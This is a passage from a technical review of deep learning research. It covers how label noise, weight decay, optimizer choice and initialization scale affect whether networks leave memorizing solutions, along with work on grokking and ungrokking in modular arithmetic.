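Plain SGD stays at a perfect fit because the gradients there are zero or very small. With a squared-error loss, each example's gradient is proportional to its error, so when every error is zero, the gradient of every batch is zero. The noise in SGD comes from differences between batch gradients, so it disappears too. With the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, the gradients never quite reach zero, but they become very small as the predicted probability of each training label approaches 1.

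Momentum can't restart a network in this state, because it only carries over previous steps. It probably helps earlier, just after the switch to the true labels, when the errors are large and longer steps can take the network far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues note that a huge step size for a few iterations might also move plain SGD away from that point, so they kept to standard schedules to exclude this effect. Their result therefore applies to plain SGD with ordinary step sizes.

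In a harder test, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, trained a ResNet18 first on random labels and then on the true ones, and used the result as their starting point. This network fitted the true labels perfectly and had a test accuracy of 48%. They then continued training with label noise, giving each label in the batch a 20% chance of being altered at every step, for that step only. The network could no longer have zero error on every batch, so its weights kept changing.

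In the product model from the previous section, with output ab and correct answer 4, this movement can carry the weights from an unbalanced solution to a balanced one. Without noise, a run that has reached (4, 1) keeps its imbalance a² − b² of 15. If we instead add 1 to the correct answer or subtract 1 from it, at random, at every step, the error is no longer zero even at (4, 1), and each step of size η multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − 4η². With a step size of 0.01, the imbalance falls a hundredfold in roughly 10,000 steps, and the weights drift from (4, 1) to near (2, 2) without weight decay.

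The drift reduces the norm in this model, but in general it reduces sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises around the current weights. Damian and colleagues measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's curvatures along each weight. In the product model this is 2(a² + b²), which falls from 34 at (4, 1) to 16 at (2, 2). The noise makes the weights jitter around the zero-loss set. The same jitter raises the loss more where sharpness is higher, and the gradient slowly pushes the weights towards flatter regions.

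Damian and colleagues proved that SGD with label noise behaves like gradient descent on the loss

L(θ) + λR(θ), with λ = ησ²/B

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and B the batch size. For small step sizes, R is a quarter of the trace of the Hessian. The theorem covers runs that begin at a perfect fit, and guarantees that they come close to a stationary point of the new loss, where its gradient is nearly zero, in a number of steps that doesn't grow explosively. With momentum β, λ is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − β), or 10 for the usual value of 0.9. Momentum thus strengthens this form of implicit regularization, provided that some noise remains for it to amplify.

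Without augmentation or weight decay, label noise raised the network's test accuracy from 48% to within one percentage point of what ordinary SGD reaches from a random start. Label noise also reached the ordinary level from a milder bad start, a network trained without batch noise that had 76% test accuracy. Test accuracy rose as the trace of the Hessian fell. The experiment used only three seeds, but the improvement is far too large to be chance. *How to escape sharp minima with random perturbations* (2023) later used the same 48% start to test a method for escaping it by perturbing the network's weights instead of its labels.

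The theorem doesn't prove that the flatter solution generalizes. Damian and colleagues connect sharpness to test error only through an informal argument that drops some terms. The theorem also depends on deliberately added noise. With the ordinary noise of random batches, training may not reduce any fixed quantity, and Damian and colleagues give an example in which SGD cycles forever.

### What random-label training leaves in the weights

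In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) found that networks first trained on random labels often learn faster in later training than networks with a random start. In one experiment, they trained a VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 different images. It learned the new images faster than a network with a random start, whether the new labels were real or random. Training on random labels also tends to enlarge the weights, which can change the speed of later training, so Maennel and colleagues scaled the weights back to their original length before the second round of training. Liu and colleagues don't rescale the weights, so their start differs from a random one in scale as well as location.

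The speed-up comes largely from the early layers. Each filter in the first layer processes small patches of the image, and these patches vary much more in some directions than in others; for example, neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together. Maennel and colleagues proved, for normally distributed inputs, that training on random labels makes the filters vary along the same directions as the data. They then drew new random filters with the same statistics, and a small network starting from these filters learned almost as fast as one that had already been trained on random labels. This suggests that the network benefits from information about the images rather than from the memorized labels.

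Suitable filters can even be calculated from the images, without any training on random labels. In a small network with three convolutional layers, such filters raised test accuracy after 100 training steps from 31% to 40%. After 1,000 steps, the advantage had shrunk to three percentage points.

The later layers can cancel the benefit of pretraining on random labels. When Maennel and colleagues changed the initialization scale and the number of random classes, pretraining slowed training on the second set instead of speeding it up. Many ReLU units in the later layers responded to very few of the new images, and some stopped responding to any image as soon as the labels changed. A unit that outputs zero for every image receives no gradient, so the network had lost part of its capacity. The effect was smaller in wider networks.

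*Learning from setbacks*, a 2023 workshop abstract, contrasts these positive effects with the damage that Liu and colleagues found, and examines when a random-label start leads to poor generalization. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Maennel and colleagues focused on how fast networks learn and Liu and colleagues on how well they perform after training. In the VGG16 experiment, final test accuracy on real labels was lower after random-label training, even in the set-up where that training had sped up learning.

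Memorizing networks also contain more useful information than their predictions show. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on data in which they had randomized between 20% and 100% of the labels. For each class, they found the directions in which a single layer's outputs for the training images varied most, and they assigned each new image to the class whose directions it matched best. This simple classifier, called a probe, was usually much more accurate on new images than the network itself. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the probe's test accuracy was up to 119% higher in relative terms, or a little more than double, even though it was built with the same corrupted labels. When they built the probe with the true labels, the gain was as much as 229%.

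Liu and colleagues' starting point corresponds to the extreme case, in which all the labels are random. Those labels contain no information about the classes, so only the probe with true labels is relevant. Its success suggests that fitting random labels doesn't erase what a network needs to tell the classes apart. This would help explain why a suitable training recipe can repair the damage in a single run of ordinary length.

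But the networks contained some of that information before training. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, measured the probes' accuracy throughout training and found that it was well above chance even when the network's weights were still random. When the labels were heavily corrupted, probes on some early layers of the untrained ResNet18 had higher test accuracy than the network itself reached at any point in training. In most of the other networks, the probe and the network improved together at first. The network then lost much of its accuracy as it memorized the wrong labels, while the best probes lost less.

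They also converted one of their probes, a linear one, into new weights for the last layer. In many cases this improved the network's test accuracy without further training. So, at least when labels are partly corrupted, some of the damage comes from how the last layer uses the features rather than from the features themselves.

### Many different memorizing networks

The 20 networks of Attri and Guth agreed on their random training labels but not on new images. This shows that networks that memorize the same labels can compute different functions, so a random-label start is not a single bad starting point. The disagreement also rules out a simple account of memorization, in which every network labels a new image by finding the most similar training image according to some shared measure of similarity, because such networks would agree on new images.

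When Attri and Guth replaced the photographs with random pixels, the networks disagreed about as much as if their answers were independent. They disagreed somewhat less when given photographs with random labels.

The networks also did not store each example separately. According to the curve Attri and Guth fitted to their measurements, a network needed about 36 passes through the 50,000 images to learn 95% of their random labels, but about 59 passes when trained on only a sixteenth of the images. The number of passes still fell as the set grew when they used larger batches and step sizes to keep the number of training steps per pass roughly constant, so the difference is not only due to larger sets giving more steps per pass.

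The damage in Liu and colleagues' experiment varied little between seeds, even though memorizing networks differ so much. With plain SGD, the five ResNet18 runs from random-label starts averaged 56.0% accuracy, with a reported variation of only 0.9 points. A network's accuracy after such a start seems to depend little on which memorizing function it learned, though networks with equal accuracy may make different mistakes.

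### Adaptive optimizers and transformers

All the repair experiments above used convolutional networks and SGD. Most language models are transformers trained with Adam or a related optimizer, so it is uncertain how well the results carry over to them.

Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) proved in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* that Adam with label noise also drifts among perfect fits towards flatter ones, but by a different measure of flatness. SGD reduces the sum of the curvatures along the individual weights, while Adam reduces the sum of their square roots. Adam's measure favours solutions in which a few weights have large curvature and the rest have almost none. This helped in a sparse regression problem, where Adam found the true rule from less data than SGD. It gave no advantage in matrix factorization, where the true solution has low rank but isn't sparse. Under label noise, both optimizers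 can therefore move away from a perfect fit that generalizes poorly, but they may reach different solutions, and which is better depends on the task.

Das and colleagues ran the closest experiments with adaptive optimizers. They found that Adam, AdamW and Muon largely remove the influence of the starting weights, but they varied only the scale of a random initialization.

*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) examines when transformers need weight decay during training. On a task that requires combining operations in new ways, weight decay mattered during an early window, before the network had settled on a memorizing solution. Once the network was moving toward the generalizing solution, weight decay was no longer necessary. Those transformers began from random weights, so the result is about avoiding memorization rather than undoing it. In Liu and colleagues' image networks, weight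 decay still repaired most of the damage after the network had memorized every random label.

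## Experiments that change only the size of the random starting weights

A random-label start changes both the location of the weights and their size. Das and colleagues changed only the size. They trained a small image network thousands of times from random weights at 25 different scales and measured how much of the difference survived training. The starting scale changed test accuracy by more than 26 percentage points under one training recipe and had no measurable effect under another. Its effect seems more lasting in experiments with transformers on arithmetic, where it determined which rule the network learned.

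### Initialization memory in image networks

In their main experiment, Das and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a convolutional network with nine layers and 6.6 million weights, on CIFAR-10. They drew the starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ divided by the square root of the number of inputs to each unit, so σ = 1 is an ordinary starting scale. They varied σ from 0.1 to 2.5, tried five optimizers and five batch sizes, and ran each combination with ten seeds, for a total of 6,250 runs. Each run lasted 300 epochs without augmentation. The step size began at 0.001, a hundredth of the usual value for SGD on this task, and fell gradually. They chose this weak recipe to make any influence of the starting weights visible.

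They define initialization memory as the gap between the best and worst test accuracy across the starting scales, after averaging over seeds. For each run, they tested the network from the epoch with the lowest loss on 10,000 validation images set aside from the training set.

With plain SGD and batches of 128, test accuracy was 85.0% at σ = 0.1, 67.5% at σ = 1 and 58.6% at σ = 2.5. The spread was 26.5 points (calculated before rounding), although the networks had more than 99.5% training accuracy at every scale. After longer training (5,000 epochs at a constant step size), the spread was still about 26 points, though this check used a single seed and five scales.

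With the same data, step size and number of epochs, the spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Adam ran without weight decay, so weight decay can't explain its result. The weights showed the same contrast. Under SGD, networks that started with larger weights also ended with larger ones, while the other three optimizers brought all the networks to a similar weight norm.

The contrast between SGD and Adam doesn't depend on the rule for choosing the epoch. At the end of training in batches of 128, validation accuracy under SGD was 85.6% from the smallest starting weights and 61.2% from the largest, while under Adam it was 88.5% and 86.3%. The rule does complicate the comparison a little, because in batches of 16 Adam's validation loss was lowest at around the sixth epoch, before the network had fitted its training data.

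These networks use batch normalization, which may explain why the starting scale matters so much to SGD. Batch normalization rescales each unit's output to a standard spread, so multiplying all the weights into a unit by 25 doesn't change what the network computes. But the gradient becomes 25 times smaller while the weights are 25 times larger, so the size of each SGD step relative to the weights, called the effective learning rate, is 625 times smaller. A run from σ = 2.5 has a far lower effective learning rate than a run from σ = 0.1, and its features probably stay close to their random starting values, as in the lazy regime. Adam adjusts for the size of the gradients, so with Adam the effective learning rates differ only 25-fold.

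In deeper networks, part of the spread comes from failing to learn the training set rather than memorizing it. ResNet-56 had a spread of 24.2 points under SGD, but it reached only 61% training accuracy with the largest starting weights.

### Recipes that remove the spread

A larger step size reduced SGD's initialization memory, especially with small batches. Raising the step size from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the spread from 22.8 to 9.7 points with batches of 16, but only from 26.5 to 23.8 with batches of 128. At the larger step size, adding an L2 penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 reduced the spread to 0.3 points for both batch sizes.

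With augmentation alone and the small step size, a gap of 8.3 points remained with batches of 16 and 18.9 points with batches of 128. The 18.9-point gap is hard to interpret because the network with the largest starting weights reached only 76% training accuracy with augmentation.

Das and colleagues also tried a standard tuned recipe, with a step size of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and augmentation. In batches of 128, it reached 94.2% test accuracy from both σ = 0.1 and σ = 2.5, the highest accuracy in the study. This matches Liu and colleagues' finding that random-label starts did no lasting damage under a full recipe. Das and colleagues tested only these two extremes, so an intermediate scale could have done better or worse. In batches of 16, the same recipe was unstable, and some runs nearly diverged in the first epoch.

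### Three clocks for forgetting

Fitting the training data and training for many epochs are both poor guides to whether a network has lost the influence of its starting scale. Das and colleagues propose three other quantities, each of which adds up one kind of forgetting over all the steps of a run:

T_SGD = (1/B) Σ η²

T_L2 = λ Σ η

T_adapt = Σ η

Here η is the step size, B is the batch size and λ is the strength of weight decay. The formulas come from models like the product model, where weight decay changes the imbalance between the weights in proportion to λη at each step, while the finite size of SGD's steps changes it only in proportion to η². Part of this finite-step change comes from batch noise, and that part is smaller with larger batches. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately, so changes that would cancel under gradient flow no longer cancel,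 and the imbalance can change in proportion to η.

In the runs with the low step size of 0.001, 300 epochs on 40,000 training images in batches of 128 take about 94,000 steps. The SGD clock reaches 94,000 × 0.001² / 128, or about 0.0007. After 5,000 epochs it is only 0.012, which fits the finding that the influence of the starting weights had barely faded in the longer run. With batches of 16 and a step size of 0.01, the clock reaches 4.7 and the spread falls to 9.7 points.

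For weight decay, Das and colleagues compare two runs with a step size of 0.01 in batches of 128. A clock of 0.94 left a spread of 17.4 points and a clock of 4.7 left 0.9. The other settings they tried at this batch size allow a fuller check:

| Step size | L2 coefficient | Weight-decay clock | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 23.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.47 | 21.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 18.5 |
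| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 17.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.4 | 0.3 |

The two settings with a clock of 0.94 have step sizes that differ by a factor of ten, yet they leave almost the same spread. This is good evidence that the spread depends on the product of step size and weight decay, although most of these results come from one seed. The clock values ignore the gradual fall in step size, and accounting for it would roughly halve them. With that correction, the imbalance in the product model would shrink to about 39% of its starting value at an uncorrected clock of 0.94, and to about 1% at 4.7. The large drop in the spread between those two clock values is therefore about what exponential decay would produce.

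The SGD clock fits less well. In batches of 16 with a step size of 0.1 and no penalty, it reaches about 470, but a spread of 4.5 points remains. Those networks averaged only 91% training accuracy, so the large steps apparently made training too noisy to fit the data. For Adam, the clock is about 750 in batches of 16, 94 in batches of 128 and 47 in batches of 256. The corresponding spreads are 1.6, 4.3 and 5.3 points, growing as the clock falls, as expected.

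Das and colleagues also measured how steeply validation accuracy changed with σ at each epoch. When they plotted this slope against the clocks instead of epochs, the curves for different batch sizes roughly lined up. They use the clocks to organize the results and don't present them as a theorem about real networks.

### Composing two operations or copying a familiar answer

In the arithmetic experiments of *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions by Reasoning or Memorizing*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to apply two operations in a row, then tested them on a pair of operations left out of the training data, rather than on new examples of familiar pairs. A transformer processes a sequence of symbols, or tokens, and its attention layers move information between positions in the sequence.

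Each input is a sequence of nine numbers. The numbers 1 to 4 are instructions, called anchors: 1 means add 5, 2 means add 1, 3 means subtract 2, and 4 means subtract 8. Two anchors appear next to each other, and the network has to apply them to the number just before them, which is between 20 and 99. The other six numbers don't affect the answer. For an input that begins 23, 1, 2, the answer is 23 + 5 + 1 = 29.

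Four anchors form 16 ordered pairs, and the training answers follow the rules for 14 of them. The pair (3, 4) is a deliberate exception: the rules give x − 2 − 8 = x − 10, but the training data give x − 6. The reversed pair (4, 3) never appears in training. A network that has learned the four operations separately should answer x − 10 for it, while a network that treats (4, 3) as the same pair as (3, 4) should answer x − 6. If the number x is 50, the answers are 40 and 44.

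Zhang, Lin and colleagues drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to a layer, so a larger γ means smaller weights. For a layer with 400 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.05 at γ = 0.5, a common default, and 0.008 at γ = 0.8. The researchers varied γ and the number of layers and recorded how the networks answered the pair (4, 3). Networks with small starting weights answered x − 10, and those with larger ones answered x − 6. Networks with large starting weights and many layers did poorly even on the pairs they had trained on.

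For each seed and setting, they trained with nine step sizes and recorded the highest accuracy for each of the two answers, then averaged over three seeds. The map therefore shows which answers a network can reach from a given starting scale, and a single run with a fixed step size could give a less clear-cut result. They also trained GPT-2, a standard language-model architecture, from scratch on the task and found the same trend, using a narrower range of scales and four runs at each scale.

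The x − 6 answer is defensible, because a network can fit the entire training set while ignoring the order of the anchors. Order makes no difference on the 14 regular pairs, since adding 5 and then 1 is the same as adding 1 and then 5. A network that ignores order needs ten rules: one for each of the four doubled anchors and one for each of the six mixed pairs. A network that composes needs only four operations, but it has to store (3, 4) as an exception. Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that the unseen pair has no natural correct answer, and they interpret the result as a preference.

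### Why a small start might favour composition

The trained networks used different methods. In a two-layer network that composed, the first attention layer copied the number to each anchor's position, where the network could combine it with each operation separately. The second layer then combined the results. In a network that gave the symmetric answer, the first layer merged the two anchors, so (3, 4) and (4, 3) looked nearly the same from then on, and the second layer added the number.

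Zhang, Lin and colleagues explain the preference by complexity. A network with tiny weights can compute very little at first and has to grow its weights to fit the data, so it should tend to find a solution with few separate parts. In the networks that composed, many first-layer units had weight vectors pointing in a few shared directions, a pattern called condensation, and the internal vectors for the numbers were arranged in numerical order. Networks that started with large weights showed neither pattern. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because condensation could be a side effect of small starting weights rather than the reason the networks composed.

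In *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025) trained a small transformer on a mixture of addition problems and problems with arbitrary answers, which it could only memorize. With small starting weights (γ = 0.8), it learned the additions much sooner than the arbitrary answers and did well on an unseen combination. With larger starting weights (γ = 0.3), it learned both at nearly the same rate and made almost no progress on the unseen combination.

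When the weights are very small, the network starts by giving every possible answer about the same probability. The first updates to a token's embedding, the vector that represents it, therefore depend only on how often each answer appears with that token. When the task is addition, larger numbers appear with larger answers on average, so each token receives a different update and the network can soon distinguish the tokens. When the answers are arbitrary but drawn from the same range, all the tokens receive almost the same update.

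The mechanism also works without reasoning. Yao and colleagues tested this with a second set of arbitrary answers, drawn from a range that depended on the tokens. The network still had to memorize each answer, but it learned them much faster than answers drawn from one range shared by all tokens. Small starting weights therefore seem to favour tokens with distinctive answer statistics, which are often found in rule-based tasks. Yao and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on a mixture of logic puzzles and children's stories, and its loss fell faster on the puzzles. However, the puzzles come from templates, so they may just be easier to predict.

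*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* tested the claim on a related task with much smaller transformers. The task used eight operations, each a random rearrangement of 16 symbols, so their order usually mattered. Of the 64 possible pairs of operations, 19 were kept out of training and used for testing. Without weight decay, accuracy on these unseen pairs was only 13–17% at every starting scale. With moderate weight decay it reached 90%, and starting weights of about standard size worked best. At 1.1 times the standard scale, all 12 seeds scored at least 84%, while at half the standard scale only 8 of 12 scored above 50%. Too much weight decay prevented composition at standard and larger scales. Small starting weights are therefore not enough for composition on this task, and reducing them further can lower the chance of success within a fixed training time.

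### Larger language models

The group around Zhang and Xu has since moved to language models trained on ordinary text. Some of their experiments change weight decay together with the starting scale, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports that models with small starting weights and strong weight decay did better than models with large starting weights and weak weight decay on several reasoning tasks and on web text.

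Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, made the same joint change in much larger models. It raised the score of a model with 0.9 billion weights, trained on 600 billion tokens, from 21.8% to 40.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score of a model with 2.4 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, rose from 52.8% to 63.8%. Weight decay was ten times stronger in both of the higher-scoring models. The larger model's starting weights were only slightly smaller than the default (γ = 0.58 instead of 0.5), because training had become unstable. In a layer with 2,048 inputs, that divides their standard deviation by about 1.8. The stronger weight decay may therefore account for much of the gain.

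Results from smaller models in the same study support this reading. Hang and colleagues trained models with 180 million weights from five starting scales. The final norm still depended on the starting scale when weight decay was weak or absent, but with the strongest weight decay, all five reached similar small norms, much as in the image networks.

*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) changed only the starting scale. Raising γ from 0.5 to 1 makes the starting weights about 45 times smaller in a layer with 2,048 inputs. The smaller weights lowered the loss on new text by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion weights, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion.

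They trace the shrinking benefit to two features of the architecture. One is a small constant in the normalization layers, which divide a signal by the square root of its average squared size plus that constant. With γ = 1, the average squared size is about 0.0000002, far below the usual constant of 0.00001, so the constant dominates and the layer no longer normalizes properly. The other is that attention layers tend to focus on the first token, and the small start strengthened this tendency. Reducing the constant and adding gates to the attention layers hardly changed the loss from the ordinary start but lowered it considerably from the small one. Adding up the reported changes for the 1.5-billion-weight model gives a gap in loss of roughly 0.08 between the two starts.

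The smaller start improved factual recall as well as reasoning. With both changes in place, it raised the score on GSM8K from 2.7% to 7.6% and the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, from 8.8% to 13.0%. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the gain was only 1.3 points. Making the start even smaller, with γ above 1, increased the loss. The models saw their 36 billion training tokens only once, so they never came close to fitting the training data perfectly. The study therefore shows that a small start can help a model learn more from one pass through the data, but it doesn't test whether the start determines which of two perfect fits a model reaches.

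### Whether the two results conflict

Das and colleagues found that a good training recipe removes the influence of the starting scale, while Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the scale determines what a transformer learns. These results are compatible, partly because the two groups measured different things. Where training succeeded, the transformers did well on new inputs with familiar pairs of anchors, so initialization memory calculated from accuracy on those inputs would be small. Yet the networks gave opposite answers on the unseen pair, (4, 3), depending on the starting scale. Similarly, a spread of 0.0 points on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that the networks would agree on unfamiliar kinds of images.

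Zhang, Lin and colleagues found a similar result on COGS, a test of sentence interpretation. Networks trained with two different starting scales both scored over 99% on new sentences of familiar types, but their scores differed clearly on unfamiliar combinations. Weight decay also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the starting scale alone.

The training recipes also differed more than the optimizer names suggest. The transformers were trained with AdamW (Adam with weight decay), which removed most of the starting point's influence on CIFAR-10. But the transformer runs used small step sizes and a weight-decay coefficient of 0.01. Over about 92,000 steps, accounting for changes in step size, their weight-decay clock reached at most 0.14, far too little to erase much of that influence. Their adaptive clock reached between 5 and 14, compared with about 47 for the Adam runs on CIFAR-10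 with batches of 128. This comparison is rough because nobody has checked whether the clocks carry over from image networks to transformers.

A further experiment by Zhang, Lin and colleagues is consistent with this. They kept the starting scale at γ = 0.5, left both (3, 4) and (4, 3) out of training, and varied the step size and weight decay. Higher values of both led to more composition. At the strongest settings, the weight-decay clock would reach about 8, well past the level at which the spread disappeared on CIFAR-10. Raising the step size and weight decay can thus push a network with ordinary starting weights towards the solution that small starting weights favour. But the experiment used only one starting scale, so it doesn't show that networks started at different scales end up with the same rule.

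The timing of weight decay also matters, even when the total amount is the same. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, applying weight decay for 5,000 steps in the middle of a 20,000-step run gave 74–93% accuracy on unseen pairs, while applying the same amount during the first 5,000 steps gave 15%. With the same total, starting the early period 100 steps later raised the average to 61%, and starting it 400 steps later raised it to 93%.

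## Grokking experiments: what makes a network leave a memorizing solution

Small networks that grok arithmetic tasks start from ordinary random weights, memorize the training data, and later generalize without any change to their training. Weight decay usually causes this shift and largely sets its speed, but some networks generalize without it. Whether a network ends up generalizing depends mainly on how much training data it has. In a middle range of data, however, a network that already generalizes can partly keep its solution even though a network starting from random weights doesn't reach one.

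### Completing an addition table

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, 3 + 4 = 2, because the count returns to 0 after 4. The full addition table has 25 entries. Suppose a network trains on ten of them and must predict the other 15. It receives each number as a separate symbol, with no sign that 3 comes between 2 and 4, so it can learn about the symbols only from how they combine. It can fit the ten entries by memorizing them, but that doesn't help it predict the other 15.

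In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 weights on tables of this kind, including addition and division modulo 97 (a clock with 97 hours) and the composition of permutations of five objects. In their best-known run, a network trained on half of the division table answered nearly all of the training entries correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalizing before step 100,000 and approached 100% accuracy on the other half only near step 1,000,000. The loss on the held-out entries rose for most of the first 100,000 steps before falling, so stopping training when it started to rise would have left a network that only memorized.

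Accuracy on the training and held-out entries rose together when the training set was larger, but the delay between them grew quickly as the training set shrank. When it covered 25–30% of the permutation table, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most of the other changes Power and colleagues tried. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y, no network generalized within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of its table.

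### What the generalizing network computes

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds after it has grokked. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the method. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. On the five-hour clock, each hour takes up 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The angles add up to 504°, and subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 144°, the position of 2.

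The network then gives every possible answer c a score, called a logit:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here a and b are the inputs, p is the modulus, and the sum runs over a few whole numbers k. For 3 + 4 on the five-hour clock, with k = 1 alone, the answer 2 scores 1, the answers 1 and 3 score 0.31, and the answers 0 and 4 score −0.81. One circle isn't enough for a large modulus, because neighbouring answers score almost the same. With p = 113 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. With k = 40, the same wrong answer scores −0.61, so its total over the two circles is 0.39, compared with 2 for the right answer.

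This method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs the network has never seen. The network usually settles on the values of k that happened to be strongest in its random starting weights, so networks with different seeds can compute the same function with different circles.

### Grokking from large starting weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attributed the delay in generalization to the norm of the weights. When they trained networks at different fixed norms, the training loss was high at small norms and close to zero above a certain value. The test loss was lowest in a middle range, the "Goldilocks zone". A network that starts above this zone soon reaches nearby weights that fit the training data perfectly. Weight decay then shrinks the weights until their norm enters the zone. As in the theory of shells and a core, the delay is inversely proportional to the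 strength of weight decay and grows with the logarithm of the starting norm.

If this account is right, large starting weights should cause grokking in tasks that don't normally show it. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced this kind of delay in three such tasks. They trained a network with enlarged starting weights on 1,000 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and its test accuracy rose long after it had fitted those images. A network that judged film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size, fitted 1,000 reviews within about 100 steps and began to generalize around step 1,000. In the third task, predicting a property of molecules, tripling the starting weights delayed the drop in test loss until about step 10,000.

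The MNIST example is weaker evidence than it first appeared. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, repeated it and measured the quality of the network's features separately from how well its last layer used them. They trained a linear probe on the features at each stage, and the probe's accuracy fell while the network was memorizing, so training was making the features worse. The network's final test accuracy was only about 80%. With a standard training recipe, the delay and the deterioration both disappeared, but this control removed the large initial weights and the small training set together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The example shows a network recovering late from an unfavourable set-up, with no sign that it found a better rule during the delay.

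In modular arithmetic, ordinary starting weights are enough to cause a delay between memorizing and generalizing. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark found that the norm of the weights grows well beyond its starting value while the network memorizes, then falls below that value when it generalizes. Training therefore added most of the norm that the network has to lose.

An experiment by Power and colleagues supports this. They used weight decay that pulls the weights toward their starting values instead of toward zero. In the linear model, this would permanently preserve what remains of the starting weights, so it couldn't improve generalization. In the transformers, it helped almost as much as ordinary weight decay.

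### Competition between two circuits

Varma and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which a network contains both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit. A circuit is an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, and it is efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. Larger logits for the correct answers lower the cross-entropy loss, while weight decay penalizes the norm needed to produce them. Training can therefore lower the total loss by weakening an inefficient circuit and strengthening an efficient one. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient but is learned more slowly, the network memorizes first and generalizes later.

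They checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and the other correct only on the training examples. Training could change only the strength of each table. Generalization was delayed when the fully correct table needed less norm than the other but gained strength more slowly. When the fully correct table needed more norm, it never grew, and when both tables gained strength equally fast, there was no delay. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks satisfy them.

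The amount of data should matter because a memorizing circuit has to store every additional example, while the generalizing circuit already handles it. Varma and colleagues tested this by training some transformers on random labels, which the networks could only memorize, and others on large parts of the addition table, where over 95% of the output came from the circular method. As the number of examples grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce logits of a given size, while the generalizing networks needed about the same norm.

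The two circuits should then be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Weight decay favours the generalizing circuit above that size, but below it favours memorization, even in a network that already generalizes.

### Ungrokking

Varma and colleagues tested that last prediction by starting from networks that had already generalized. They trained one-layer transformers on the whole table for addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 entries, until every answer was correct. They then continued training, with weight decay, on a small part of the table that contained no new or wrong examples. They used seven subset sizes, from 390 to 1,494 entries (about 3% to 12% of the table), and ten seeds for each.

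On the smallest sets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, a change called "ungrokking". On the largest sets the networks kept generalizing, and on sets in between they settled at intermediate accuracies. Changing the strength of weight decay hardly affected the final accuracy for a given amount of data, as the theory predicts. Ungrokking also appeared in nine other tasks, and in most of them weight decay again did not affect the amount of data at which it began.

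This is strong evidence that the starting point alone doesn't decide the outcome. The networks began at a correct solution with almost no training error left to reduce, and still moved to a memorizing one. The data hardly pushed them away from where they started, so weight decay must have caused most of the movement. With too little data, weight decay had the opposite effect from the one in the random-label experiments on images, where it helped move networks from memorizing to generalizing solutions.

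The starting point did matter for intermediate amounts of data. Runs from a generalizing start ended at about 70% test accuracy with 800–1,000 examples, while a run from a random start needed about 2,000 to reach the same level. Part of this gap may exist only because networks take longer to generalize from a random start. When Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random starts on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, many stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully, and at least six were still at that stage when training ended.

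But delay may not be the full explanation. On the small training sets, networks from a generalizing start always converged to a lower training loss than networks from a random start, so the random starts had apparently led to worse solutions by the training objective, even with weight decay. Varma and colleagues therefore call the idea of a single critical dataset size an oversimplification, since the start affects which circuits training finds.

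### Whether the norm has to fall

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found some support for the idea of a favourable norm. They recorded the typical weight size when test accuracy reached 99% on addition modulo 97. It averaged 0.022 across five networks of the same width that differed in architecture, activation function and weight decay. Two of these networks differed only in activation function, one using ReLU and the other GELU, a smoother alternative. They generalized at almost the same weight size (0.0219 and 0.0236), although the ReLU network took 180,000 steps to do so after memorizing and the GELU network took 54,000.

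These are single runs, and the values range from 0.016 to 0.025, so the threshold is only approximate. Leaving the memorizing solution could also cause the norm to fall, since a network that switches to a more efficient circuit needs a smaller norm.

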